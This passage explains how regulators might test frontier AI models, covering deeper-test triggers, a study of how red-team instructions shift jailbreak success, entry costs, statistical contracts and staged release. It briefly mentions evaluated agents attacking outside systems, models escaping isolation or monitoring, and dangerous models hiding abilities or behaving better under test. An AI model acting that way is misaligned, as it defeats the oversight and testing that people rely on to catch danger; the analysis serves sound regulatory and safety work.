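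The advantage of random deeper tests is that they show how well the first test is working. All the figures above assume a false-pass rate of 30%, but a real regulator may not know this rate. It cannot learn the rate by investigating only failures, because the dangerous models it missed are among the passes. If a regulator runs deeper tests on 78 random passes and finds 6 dangerous models, it can estimate that between about 3% and 16% of all passing models are dangerous. This range is wide, but it would alarm a regulator that had assumed 1%. Random deeper tests are especially useful when nobody knows the risk, since the developer then has nothing to disclose.

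Whether a more sensitive first test is worth its cost depends on how much the regulator loses by approving a dangerous model. Using a first test that raises the number of deeper tests from 220 to 510 catches 50 more dangerous models if the deeper test is perfect. This saves 450 units for the regulator that loses nine units for each dangerous model it approves, so the 290 extra tests are worth running if each costs less than about 1.55 units.

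### What developers use as a trigger

Developers say in their safety frameworks when they will test further. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated evaluations, which can keep up with frequent releases, with periodic "deeper dives" that validate them. The deeper dives don't require a warning sign first, so they can reveal whether the automated tests are missing something. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, the framework also treats whatever abilities a single attempt brings out as a lower bound on what the model can do.

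A fixed schedule can lead to rushed tests. Anthropic's original policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. In an October 2024 review (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and taking the best attempt. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, but it extended the interval to six months.

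A developer can also investigate a model further because it is more capable than earlier ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out a crossing with confidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for step changes or when the release decision depends on the result. This kind of trigger applies even if a model passes a danger test, but testers still need a reliable measure of the model's general ability.

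An unclear result can also trigger wider or deeper testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the highest cyber risk level in its framework. The company based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. If "we cannot rule it out" counts as an alarm, a test will flag more of the dangerous models, but also more of the safe ones.

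When the developer has private information, the regulator can base a trigger for further testing on it. OpenAI once attested to the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A developer that will not give such an assurance gives the regulator a reason to test further. If the developer and the regulator disagree about what a result would mean, they can avoid a later argument by setting the trigger before the test.

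Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a model has reached a developer's trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and phrases such as "may consider" left important decisions to the company. The scores measure what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

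### Where testers look

Most of the 12 companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on a set list of risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Deeper tests of the listed risks will not fill that gap, so testing has to extend beyond the list. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users could go unnoticed until after release.

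*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes testing with large numbers of simulated users, including children and older adults. Specialists such as developmental psychologists would then investigate the problems found in the simulations. This is wider than standard red teaming but, as with any rule that deepens testing only after a warning, the specialists may never look at a problem that the first tests miss.

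*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much a red team's findings depend on its instructions. The study first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Their instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and the time allowed ranged from half an hour to two weeks.

The researchers then varied the instructions while keeping the attacker and its method the same. They took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. It then wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. A different AI model judged the replies, of which 20,812 were usable.

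Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The success rate was 18.0% with short instructions, 14.9% with medium-length ones and 19.2% with long ones. If a regulator rejected models with an attack success rate above 20%, the five models would on average fail with examples in the instructions and pass without them.

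Naming a harm more precisely sometimes made the attacks less successful. Against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, attacks based on the broad theme of physical harm worked 13.9% of the time, but those whose instructions named a particular poison worked 5.3% of the time. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the model's refusals. The measure doesn't distinguish degrees of harm, so some of the successes under the broad theme may have been less serious. Across the whole experiment, the kind of harm tested mattered nearly as much as the target model. A typical change of model shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by a factor of 1.24.

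These effects may partly reflect other differences between the instruction sets, because there were only five sets and whether instructions had examples or definitions depended on which organisation's set they came from. The full statistical model accounted for only about 10% of the variation in success. The study also included no human red teamers, who might react differently to the same instructions. However, the main patterns recurred when a proprietary frontier model served as attacker or target.

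A regulator that receives a report of no problems should also ask to see the attacker's instructions. If the attacker is automated, repeating the exercise with different instructions takes little extra effort and widens the search.

### When the test itself causes harm

Deeper tests are often more dangerous to run because they give a model more tools, more time and fewer safeguards. In 2026, agents under evaluation acted on real outside systems, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the incident and the early evidence about Astra added urgency to the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

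Tests can also produce dangerous information. A successful red-team exercise may produce usable instructions for making a weapon. Some replies in Feffer and colleagues' experiment contained actionable harmful content, and the researchers did not publish the full set of attacks and replies. Reviewing replies also exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. An uplift trial that used the real dangerous task could also teach people how to do it.

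Testers have to decide how tightly to contain a model before testing has shown them what it can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, its highest, but the company cannot know that a model has reached that level until somebody has tested it. The framework also warned that a model able to get past isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks.

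When deciding the order of tests, testers should consider how dangerous each test is to run as well as how much it costs. Before they give a model tools, a large token budget or a version that doesn't refuse, they should check that the containment works. They should also measure the model's hacking ability early, in an environment disconnected from outside systems. The containment should be strong enough for the worst that the model could plausibly do, because a shallow test may have missed dangerous abilities.

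In the running example, about 6 of the 78 passing models picked at random for a deeper test are dangerous. The regulator doesn't know which, so it has to contain all 78 as if they were dangerous. Containment adds to the cost of every deeper test, and the regulator should include it when deciding how many to run.

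## Can the terms of testing keep developers of dangerous models from applying?

Developers choose whether to apply for testing, so the terms of testing affect which models the regulator sees. A developer that knows its model is dangerous may still apply, hoping to pass by luck.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from drug approval. A company can pay $10 million for a trial that an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective drug passes 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work expects to get back $5 million, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to get back $50 million from the same trial, so it applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

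### The entry-cost condition

Suppose approval is worth *R* to an AI developer and applying has an entry cost of *C*. This cost covers the regulator's fee and the developer's spending on the test, and the developer doesn't get it back if the model fails. A developer that knows its model is dangerous expects to receive the false-pass rate times *R*, so it applies if that is more than *C*. A developer with a safe model applies if the safe-pass rate times *R* is more than *C*. In the running example these rates are 30% and 90%, so any entry cost between 0.3*R* and 0.9*R* deters only developers of dangerous models. The table shows three entry costs when approval is worth $100 million.

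| Entry cost | Expected profit with a dangerous model | Expected profit with a safe model | Who applies | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 million | $70 million | Everyone | 60 | 720 |
| $50 million | −$20 million | $40 million | Only safe models | 0 | 720 |
| $95 million | −$65 million | −$5 million | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Raising the entry cost from $20 million to $50 million removes all 60 dangerous approvals without improving the test, because only developers of safe models still apply (a separating outcome).

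The regulator still has to run the test and refuse the models that fail, even though, if only safe models apply, the 80 that fail are safe too. If developers expected the regulator to approve models that fail, those with dangerous models would also apply. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) therefore assumes that the regulator publishes its standard in advance and cannot change it later.

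A low entry cost can also attract dangerous models that nobody would otherwise have submitted. Bates and colleagues point to the large supply of abandoned drug candidates that companies might put through a lenient trial. If a cheap AI test attracted 800 shelved models, all of them dangerous, the regulator would approve 300 dangerous models along with the 720 safe ones. The chance that an approved model is dangerous would rise from 7.7% to 29%. A regulator that still assumed 20% of submitted models were dangerous would not expect this increase, which comes from adverse selection into testing.

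If safe and dangerous models pass a test equally often, the result gives the regulator no information about a model, and no entry cost can deter only the developers of dangerous ones. For example, if both pass 70% of the time, both kinds of developer expect to receive 0.7*R*, so any entry cost admits both or neither. If dangerous models pass 85% of the time and safe models 90%, the entry cost has to fall between 0.85*R* and 0.9*R*, and the regulator would need to know *R* very precisely to hit that range.

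The calculation also assumes that approval is worth the same for both models. If the dangerous model is worth more than three times as much as the safe one, an entry cost that deters its developer also deters the safe model's developer. Shi and colleagues assume that good products earn at least as much as bad ones, which is reasonable for drugs, because patients have little use for a drug that doesn't work. But an AI model may be dangerous because it is unusually capable, and customers pay for capability. Lawsuits and recalls would make a dangerous model less valuable, but only if the harm is discovered while the developer can still pay for it.

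### Rewards that depend on the evidence

A regulator can offer something more flexible than a fixed prize for passing. Bates and colleagues call their approach *principal-agent hypothesis testing*. The principal is the regulator and the agent is the company that wants approval. They agree on a *statistical contract*, which works as follows:

1. The regulator publishes a menu of contracts. Each one states how much the developer may earn after every possible test result.
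2. The developer chooses a contract or declines them all.
3. If it chooses one, it pays the entry cost and the test takes place.
4. The developer receives a licence to earn up to the amount that its contract gives for the result.

Suppose the entry cost is $21 million and the menu has two contracts. Contract A lets the developer earn $70 million after a pass and nothing after a failure. Contract B lets it earn $63 million after a pass and refunds $3 million of the entry cost after a failure. A dangerous model brings in $21 million on average under either contract, so its developer expects only to break even. (A regulator that wanted a firm deterrent would offer slightly less.) A safe model brings in $63 million on average under A and $57 million under B.

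If the menu included a third contract that paid $80 million for a pass, every developer with a dangerous model would choose it, because such a model would bring in $24 million on average, more than the entry cost. The same problem arises if some dangerous models are harder to catch than others. If models that misbehave only in Welsh pass 60% of the time, they bring in $42 million on average under contract A, twice the entry cost. The regulator doesn't know which kind of model it is dealing with, so the expected reward must not exceed *C* for any dangerous type under any contract on the menu.

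A contract can fail to deter developers of dangerous models when it relies on something the developer reports. In *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, Ramdas (2026) considers a reward formula that uses the developer's own figure for how much its results vary by chance. If a developer with a worthless product claims an effect of 1 and a variance of 1 when the true variance is 2, its expected reward is 1.65 times the entry cost. The contract has to deter this developer whatever the true variance is.

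The reward divided by the entry cost is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the model is dangerous. Contract A's e-value is 3.33 after a pass and 0 after a failure, and contract B's is 3 after a pass and 0.14 after a failure. Bates and colleagues show that a menu gives developers of dangerous models no expected profit if and only if every contract on it is an e-value multiplied by the entry cost.

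The condition also limits how often a gamble can succeed. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20. So a contract can pay 20 times the entry cost to at most 5% of dangerous models.

Bates and colleagues prove that menus of this kind give the best worst-case result for a regulator that doesn't know how many applicants are dangerous. Nearly all of them might be, and in that case any contract that is profitable for dangerous developers leaves the regulator worse off than refusing everyone. Instead of writing out the menu, the regulator can let each developer propose a contract and then check that it meets the condition.

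A developer that is sure its model is safe and cares only about its average profit will choose an all-or-nothing contract such as A. If it could earn at most *R* from the model, its best test has a false-pass rate of *C*/*R*, where *C* is the entry cost. That rate is 20% when *R* is five times *C*, and 2% when *R* is 50 times *C*. The developer chooses the stricter test itself, so the regulator doesn't need to know *R*. Singh and colleagues find that more cautious developers, who want to avoid ending up with nothing, choose rewards proportional to the likelihood ratio, up to the most they can earn. Contract B is an example, because 3 is the safe-pass rate divided by the false-pass rate, and 0.14 is the corresponding ratio for a failure.

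*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) considers contracts in which evidence accumulates while the experiment adapts. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) covers menus in which the standard of proof, the reward and the cost depend on what the developer reports.

### How strict the test should be

If approval brings a fixed prize, the false-pass rate must be below *C*/*R*, the cost of testing divided by the prize, to deter developers of dangerous models. Bates and colleagues checked simplified versions of US drug approval against this condition, assuming that trials cost $50 million. With two successful trials required, 0.0625% of ineffective drugs pass, and submitting one loses money unless approval is worth tens of billions of dollars. With one strict trial, 0.5% pass, and a company breaks even if approval is worth $10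 billion. Under a lenient protocol that passes 4.94%, submitting an ineffective drug brings an expected profit of $444 million if approval is worth $10 billion. These figures leave out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs. The paper also cites an earlier estimate by Aleksey Tetenov that a false-pass rate of up to 15% would be strict enough for an average drug.

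For frontier AI, the same arithmetic requires a very accurate test. If testing cost a developer $50 million and release were worth $10 billion, the false-pass rate would have to be below 0.5% to deter developers of dangerous models. By the rule of three, a test would have to catch about 600 known dangerous models in a row to show that its rate is this low. The AuditBench collection of deliberately flawed models has 56. Without such an accurate test, the regulator would have to raise the entry cost, which would need to exceed $3 billion if the false-pass rate were 30%.

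A test can also be too strict. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies a regulator that announces a threshold, after which companies decide whether to apply and how much data to collect. At one critical threshold, a company whose product is only just good enough breaks even by applying. Companies with worse products already stay away at that threshold, so a stricter one turns away only good products, especially those with low revenue. The regulator's best threshold is therefore never stricter than the critical one. It may be more lenient if the regulator will accept some bad approvals to get more good ones, or close to the critical threshold if bad approvals are very harmful.

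In the running example, where approval is worth $100 million and entry costs $50 million, any false-pass rate below 50% deters developers of dangerous models from applying. Suppose the regulator lowers this rate from 30% to 10%, and doing so reduces the safe-pass rate from 90% to 60%. It still approves no dangerous models, but it now approves 480 safe ones instead of 720. If the safe-pass rate fell below 50%, nobody would apply. The regulator might not notice the loss of safe models, because developers that don't apply don't appear in its records.

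Hossain and colleagues used rough public figures to estimate the critical threshold for several kinds of drug. The usual 5% threshold was about right for drugs with median revenue, but for a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical threshold was between 10% and 20%. They assume that the regulator knows each product's costs and revenue and that companies know how good their products are. If developers don't know whether their models are dangerous, a stricter test does catch more of the dangerous ones.

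### Rules that developers can meet by mixing models

Such contracts cannot enforce some requirements. Singh and colleagues consider a regulator that sees only test results. Whether a model complies depends on its *evidence distribution*, the probability of each possible result. They prove that a set of contracts can keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex.

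*Convex* means that any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. Suppose a regulator observes one session with a model, and the session can end in cyber harm, biological harm or no harm. Under the rule, each kind of harm must occur in fewer than 10% of sessions. A developer has two models that break the rule and sends each user to one of them at random.

| | Cyber harm | Biological harm | No harm | Meets the rule? |
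|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16% | 0% | 84% | No |
| Model B | 0% | 16% | 84% | No |
| Half A, half B | 8% | 8% | 84% | Yes |

The mixture meets the rule even though neither model has become safer and 16% of sessions still end in harm. Contracts cannot solve this problem because, whatever amounts they pay for the three results, the mixture's expected reward is the average of A's and B's. If A and B both lose money, so does the mixture, and so does a single model with the same 8% rates. The regulator therefore cannot exclude A and B without also excluding models that its rule allows.

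One remedy is to limit the total rate of harm. If a model is non-compliant when 10% or more of its sessions end in harm of either kind, then A, B and every mixture of them break the rule. The drawback is that the new rule also excludes a model with 6% of each harm, which the old rule allowed.

*Closed* means that the set includes its boundary. The expected reward changes smoothly with the harm rate, so if every model with a rate above 10% loses money, a model at exactly 10% cannot make money, and the rule has to count it as non-compliant.

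The example is clearest when the contract depends on a single result. Over 1,000 sessions, model A would cause cyber harm about 160 times and the mixture about 80 times, so a contract that paid only if both harm counts were below 100 could exclude A and admit the mixture. The developer would then have met the regulator's rule as written without making either model safer. A regulator with deeper access could find out that the product consists of two models and test each one.

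Singh and colleagues say that worst-case performance across subgroups meets their condition. That doesn't seem right for a rule requiring every subgroup to reach a minimum, because two models that each fail a different subgroup can be mixed in the same way as A and B.

The first of three experiments used three prohibited models, each of which gave two of three possible results 35% of the time each and the other 30% of the time. The rarer result was different for each model, so a provider that picked among the models at random gave each result a third of the time. A regulator that compared this provider with each model separately granted it a licence, but one that also prohibited mixtures of the models did not.

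The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. A model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird, which researchers call relying on a *spurious feature*. The entry fee was 15 and the largest possible licence was 250. A model trained to rely less on the background earned the maximum licence, while a conventionally trained one never earned back its fee. However, the regulator defined non-compliance as any mixture of random guessing and a conventionally trained model, so it knew in advance what kind of model to exclude.

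The third was a simulation about fairness, in which a model had to keep the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions below 0.6. Providers with a difference of 0.4 took part, and those with 0.6 stayed out. It is unclear how this relates to the theorem. Two models with differences of 0.7 in opposite directions would average to zero, so the non-compliant set is not convex. The paper's appendix also defines that set with the inequality reversed.

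None of these experiments concerns catastrophic risk, which would be harder to regulate in this way. A model that helps with an attack once in a million sessions gives almost the same results in a short test as one that never does. The two would pass almost equally often, so the range of entry costs that would deter only the dangerous model's developer is very narrow.

### Developers that are uncertain or overconfident

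An entry cost works best when developers know whether their models are dangerous. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom know this about their drugs. If every developer in the running example thinks its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, each expects to pass 78% of the time. An entry cost above 0.78*R* then deters all of them. At 0.5*R*, they all still apply, and the regulator approves 60 dangerous models as before.

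Shi and colleagues show that even when developers have different degrees of doubt about their products, the decision to apply reveals an upper limit on the probability the applicant assigns to its product being bad. The table shows the calculation for the running example.

| Entry cost | Highest chance of danger at which a developer still applies | Chance of danger after this developer's model passes |
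|---|---|---|
| 0.5*R* | 67% | 40% |
| 0.6*R* | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7*R* | 33% | 14% |
| 0.8*R* | 17% | 6% |

To be confident about every model that passes, a regulator with a 10% limit would need an entry cost of at least 0.75*R*, and one with a 5% limit about 0.82*R*. These costs are much higher than the 0.3*R* that deters a developer that is certain its model is dangerous, and they leave developers of safe models little profit.

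The last column is correct only if developers judge their own models accurately. A developer that wrongly believes its dangerous model is safe expects to pass 90% of the time, so it applies at any entry cost below 0.9*R*. It will probably lose its money, but its model still has a 30% chance of approval. A developer also applies if its dangerous model has hidden its abilities from it, and such a model may have more than a 30% chance of passing. Suppose 50 of the 200 developers with dangerous models are sure that their models are safe and the other 150 know the truth. With an entry cost of 0.5*R*, the regulator approves 15 dangerous models and 720 safe ones, so 2% of approved models are dangerous. If all 200 are overconfident, the share returns to 7.7%.

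Raising the entry cost further can make this worse. If the cost is 0.85*R*, a careful developer who has a safe model but is only 90% sure it is safe expects to receive 0.84*R* and does not apply, while the overconfident developer with a dangerous model still does.

An entry cost gives uncertain developers a reason to examine their models before applying. Suppose approval is worth $100 million and the entry cost is $50 million. A developer that thinks its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous expects a profit of $28 million from applying. If it could first find out whether the model was dangerous and apply only if it was safe, it would expect $32 million, so the information is worth $4 million to it. If applying were free, the information would be worth nothing for this decision, because the developer would apply either way.

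### Attitudes to risk and the ability to pay

The calculations so far assume that developers care only about their average profit. Bates and colleagues show that the deterrent also works on risk-averse developers, because a gamble that loses money on average is even less attractive to them. But it will also deter some risk-averse developers with safe models. A developer that enjoys risk, or that is gambling with someone else's money, may apply when it shouldn't. For example, a company that will go bankrupt unless its model is approved may not care about losing $50 million that would otherwise go to its creditors.

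Risk aversion tends to affect small companies more. Suppose the entry cost is $80 million, approval is worth $100 million, and two companies are certain that their models are safe, but each has a 10% chance of being refused approval. Each would gain $10 million on average by applying. Suppose also that both have logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion in which every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. A company with $1 billion would apply, but one with $85 million would not, because a refusal would leave it with only $5 million.

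A company with less than $80 million cannot apply unless it can borrow the money. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every applicant starts with more than the entry cost. The regulator could charge small companies less, but developers with dangerous models could then apply through small companies if their models would be equally valuable once approved. A fixed entry cost also excludes safe models with a small market, since no developer will pay $50 million for approval worth $40 million. Singh and colleagues note that the fixed costs of certification and continuous auditing make it harder to enter a market.

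A deposit that the regulator returns after a pass is easier on developers of safe models than a fee it always keeps. If approval is worth $100 million and the deposit is $50 million, the developer of a dangerous model has an expected loss of $5 million and the developer of a safe one has an expected profit of $85 million. That profit would be only $40 million if the regulator always kept the money. The developer still has to raise the deposit, however, and it must be much larger to deter developers who are unsure whether their models are dangerous. The regulator with a 10% limit needs to discourage every developer that puts the chance of danger above 25%, which would require a deposit of $300 million.

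## How should permission to release grow with the evidence?

A regulator that runs one test and makes one decision must either refuse a model or allow its release to everybody. A regulator could instead let the developer serve a few customers on modest evidence and the public on strong evidence. Drug regulators do something similar when they approve a drug conditionally on interim results and broaden the approval as more data arrive. But if permission grows with the evidence, a developer may stop collecting data when the results happen to look good.

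### Stopping at a lucky moment

Suppose an ordinary significance test, run to its planned end, clears 5% of models that are exactly at the limit of unacceptable risk. If the developer instead checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first pass, the test clears about 13% of these models. With no limit on the number of checks, it would eventually clear all of them. The usual remedy is to fix the amount of data in advance, but then nobody can extend a promising test or end a hopeless one early.

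Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas offer a different remedy in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*. They replace the e-value, which measures the evidence from a single test, with an *e-process*, a running score that the regulator updates after every trial. If the model is dangerous, the score averages at most 1, no matter when the developer stops testing.

For example, suppose a model counts as dangerous if it withstands at most half of a series of independent attacks, and a typical safe model withstands 80%. The score starts at 1. Each attack the model withstands multiplies it by 1.6 (80/50), and each attack that succeeds multiplies it by 0.4 (20/50). For a model that withstands exactly half, the average multiplier is 1, so the developer cannot raise the expected score by choosing when to stop. For the typical safe model, the score reaches 10 after about 13 attacks on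 average and 100 after about 25.

Under Ville's inequality, the chance that a dangerous model's score ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the developer keeps testing.

### Rewards at milestones

These limits let the regulator reward the developer in stages as the score rises. Suppose the entry cost is 1, and the developer receives 5 when the score first reaches 10 and another 50 when it first reaches 100.

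| Score | Reward for reaching it | Highest chance that a dangerous model reaches it | Highest expected reward for a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| Total | 55 | | 1 |

A developer that knows its model is dangerous can expect to earn back at most its entry cost. The developer of a typical safe model will almost certainly earn the full 55 times its entry cost if it keeps testing. If the entry cost is $20 million, the first milestone might be permission to earn $100 million from selected customers, and the second might be permission to earn another $1 billion from the public.

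The regulator can choose other milestones, as long as the rewards, each divided by its score, add up to no more than the entry cost. Early rewards use up more of this limit, because a reward of 1 at a score of 10 counts as much as a reward of 10 at a score of 100.

If the developer's total reward equalled the highest score it had reached, the developer could profit from temporary luck, because it would keep its rewards if the score later fell. It would receive 10 times the entry cost at the first milestone and another 90 times at the second, so a dangerous model could earn up to 1.9 times the entry cost on average (10/10 + 90/100). If the regulator grants the reward only once, when testing ends, the reward can safely equal the final score multiplied by the entry cost.

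Entry costs deter only developers that know their models are dangerous, but the limits on the score hold whatever the developer believes. If all 200 developers of dangerous models in the running example wrongly thought their models were safe, on average at most 20 of the models would reach the first milestone and at most two the second. A single test with a 30% false-pass rate would approve 60. The limits fail if a model behaves better during tests than elsewhere, because its score then rises more than its behavior outside tests justifies.

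Chugg and colleagues assume that the developer pays only the entry cost, however many trials it runs. Each additional trial of a frontier model may be expensive, so the developer of a safe model might give up before the last milestone. In their simulations, developers could choose how strongly each result would move the score, and delay affected how well those choices worked. Simple fixed strategies earned at least 98% of the best achievable reward when developers were patient, but one of them earned only 63% when rewards lost 10% of their value with each trial and the last milestone used most of the budget.

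Testing for rare harms still takes a very large number of trials. If a dangerous model does harm in one session in a million and a safe one in one session in 10 million, it takes about 2.6 million harmless sessions to reach a score of 10, and a single harmful session divides the score by 10. Real customers may be the only practical source of that many sessions, in which case the evidence for a wider release has to come from a limited one.

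### Limited trials when nobody knows the risk

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies when a regulator should allow such a limited release. In the paper's model, a developer has finished an AI system and can sell it in two periods. A larger release in the first period exposes more people to harm but is also more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. The developer can withdraw the system before the second period.

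Developers in this model are at least as optimistic about the risk as the regulator, which cannot observe how optimistic they are. They hold these beliefs honestly. The trial therefore serves to produce information that neither side had, not to screen developers.

Suppose there are a million potential users, and the system is worth $100 to each of them per period. If it is dangerous, it does $1,000 of harm to other people per user per period. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 20%, so it expects $200 of harm per user and thinks a full release would lose $100 per user. The developer puts the chance at 5% and expects $50 of harm per user. The chance that a release reveals whether the system is dangerous is the square root of the share of users who take part, so a release to 16% of them has a 40% chance.

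Economists often recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the regulator taxes actual harm, this developer expects to pay $50 per user and releases the system to everyone. Charging the regulator's own estimate of $200 per user in advance prevents a full release, but the developer still enrols too many people in the trial. The developer is 95% sure that the trial would clear the system, so it values the trial more than the regulator does.

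| Rule | Users in the first period | Chance of learning the truth | Net benefit over both periods, as the regulator estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| Tax on actual harm | 1,000,000 | 100% | −$20 million |
| Charge for expected harm | 226,000 | 47.5% | $15.4 million |
| Limit on trial users | 160,000 | 40% | $16 million |

A regulator that knew a developer's beliefs could adjust the charge to account for them. But if it asked developers what they believed, they would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less.

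The two-stage rule avoids the question of how permission should grow with the evidence. The regulator first either permits full release or limits the number of users, then looks at the results and either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants at least as many trial users as the regulator does, so each one enrols the number the regulator allows, and the regulator gets the trial it wants without knowing what any developer believes about the risk.

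In this example, most of the improvement over a tax on actual harm comes from preventing an immediate full release. The charge for expected harm also prevents one, and comes within $0.6 million of the best result. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could match the two-stage rule if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the regulator's preferred numbers. Their argument against taxes therefore applies only to taxes that charge a constant rate per user.

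The rule is also optimal only under the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the developer's estimate of 5% were correct, an immediate full release would bring $145 million over the two periods and the two-stage rule only $46 million. Much of the difference would come from the 60% of cases in which the trial reveals nothing and the regulator withdraws the system.

### Approval or liability

An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), recommended mandatory testing combined with liability for harm. In that version, the developer also chooses how novel to make its system, and more novel systems carry more uncertain risks. Under regulatory approval alone, developers still build systems that are too risky because they bear little of the harm. Making them pay for all the harm would be enough, but limited liability (a cap on what a company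 has to pay) weakens this deterrent.

Mandatory testing restores much of the deterrent effect that liability loses when damages are capped. Suppose a developer earns $100 per user and never has to pay more than that in damages. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that its system is dangerous, it expects to pay $20 per user and releases the system. If a test then shows that the system is dangerous, the developer expects to pay the full $100 and gains nothing by selling it. The cap no longer matters much, because the developer knows about the harm before it decides on a wide release. But mandatory testing also delays systems that were safe enough to release immediately.

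The 2026 version does not refute this result. It assumes the system is already built, so it leaves out the incentive to build something safer, and it adds the disagreement about risk that the 2023 version lacked. It concludes that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risk. Approval becomes more attractive when they disagree, when companies can't pay for the damage, or when nobody can trace the damage to a particular model. A regulator that faces all of these problems could hold a developer liable for harm even after approving its model.

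### Limits that rise as the regulator learns

The two-stage rule requires the regulator to know how likely a trial of a given size is to reveal the truth. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops that assumption. Its regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether the developer can learn anything. The regulator looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

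The regulator should charge the developer a fixed fee for taking part and set a hard limit on the amount of research or on how widely the technology is used, with no extra charge for activity below the limit. A developer that discovers bad news before reaching the limit is free to stop, and the regulator, which is more cautious, would agree with that decision.

The hard limit is there because a developer may become more confident just from seeing nothing go wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster each month. After six quiet months, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to 11.7%. A developer that tolerates a 30% risk will have been expanding the release the whole time, while a regulator with a 10% limit would still want it to wait. A tax on each step may not stop a developer that stays just confident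 enough to keep going. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's worst-case loss under such a tax has no upper bound.

The regulator can raise the limit as it learns. In the example, the chance of danger falls below 10% after eight quiet months, so the regulator could allow more users. But Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the limit should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change. A developer that reports private reasons for confidence has to supply evidence that the regulator can evaluate, and a regulator without technical staff will find that evaluation difficult.

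Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies test new products under supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), although Guerreiro and colleagues date it to 2015. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

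The comparison is imperfect. The British sandbox gave companies temporary relief from some rules, so they had a reason to join. The sandbox in these economic models restrains a developer that would otherwise go further, so it has to be compulsory.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a release without waiting for a regulator to require it. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that the company gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, the organisations searched their own software for flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the programme as an example of the limited trials in their model.

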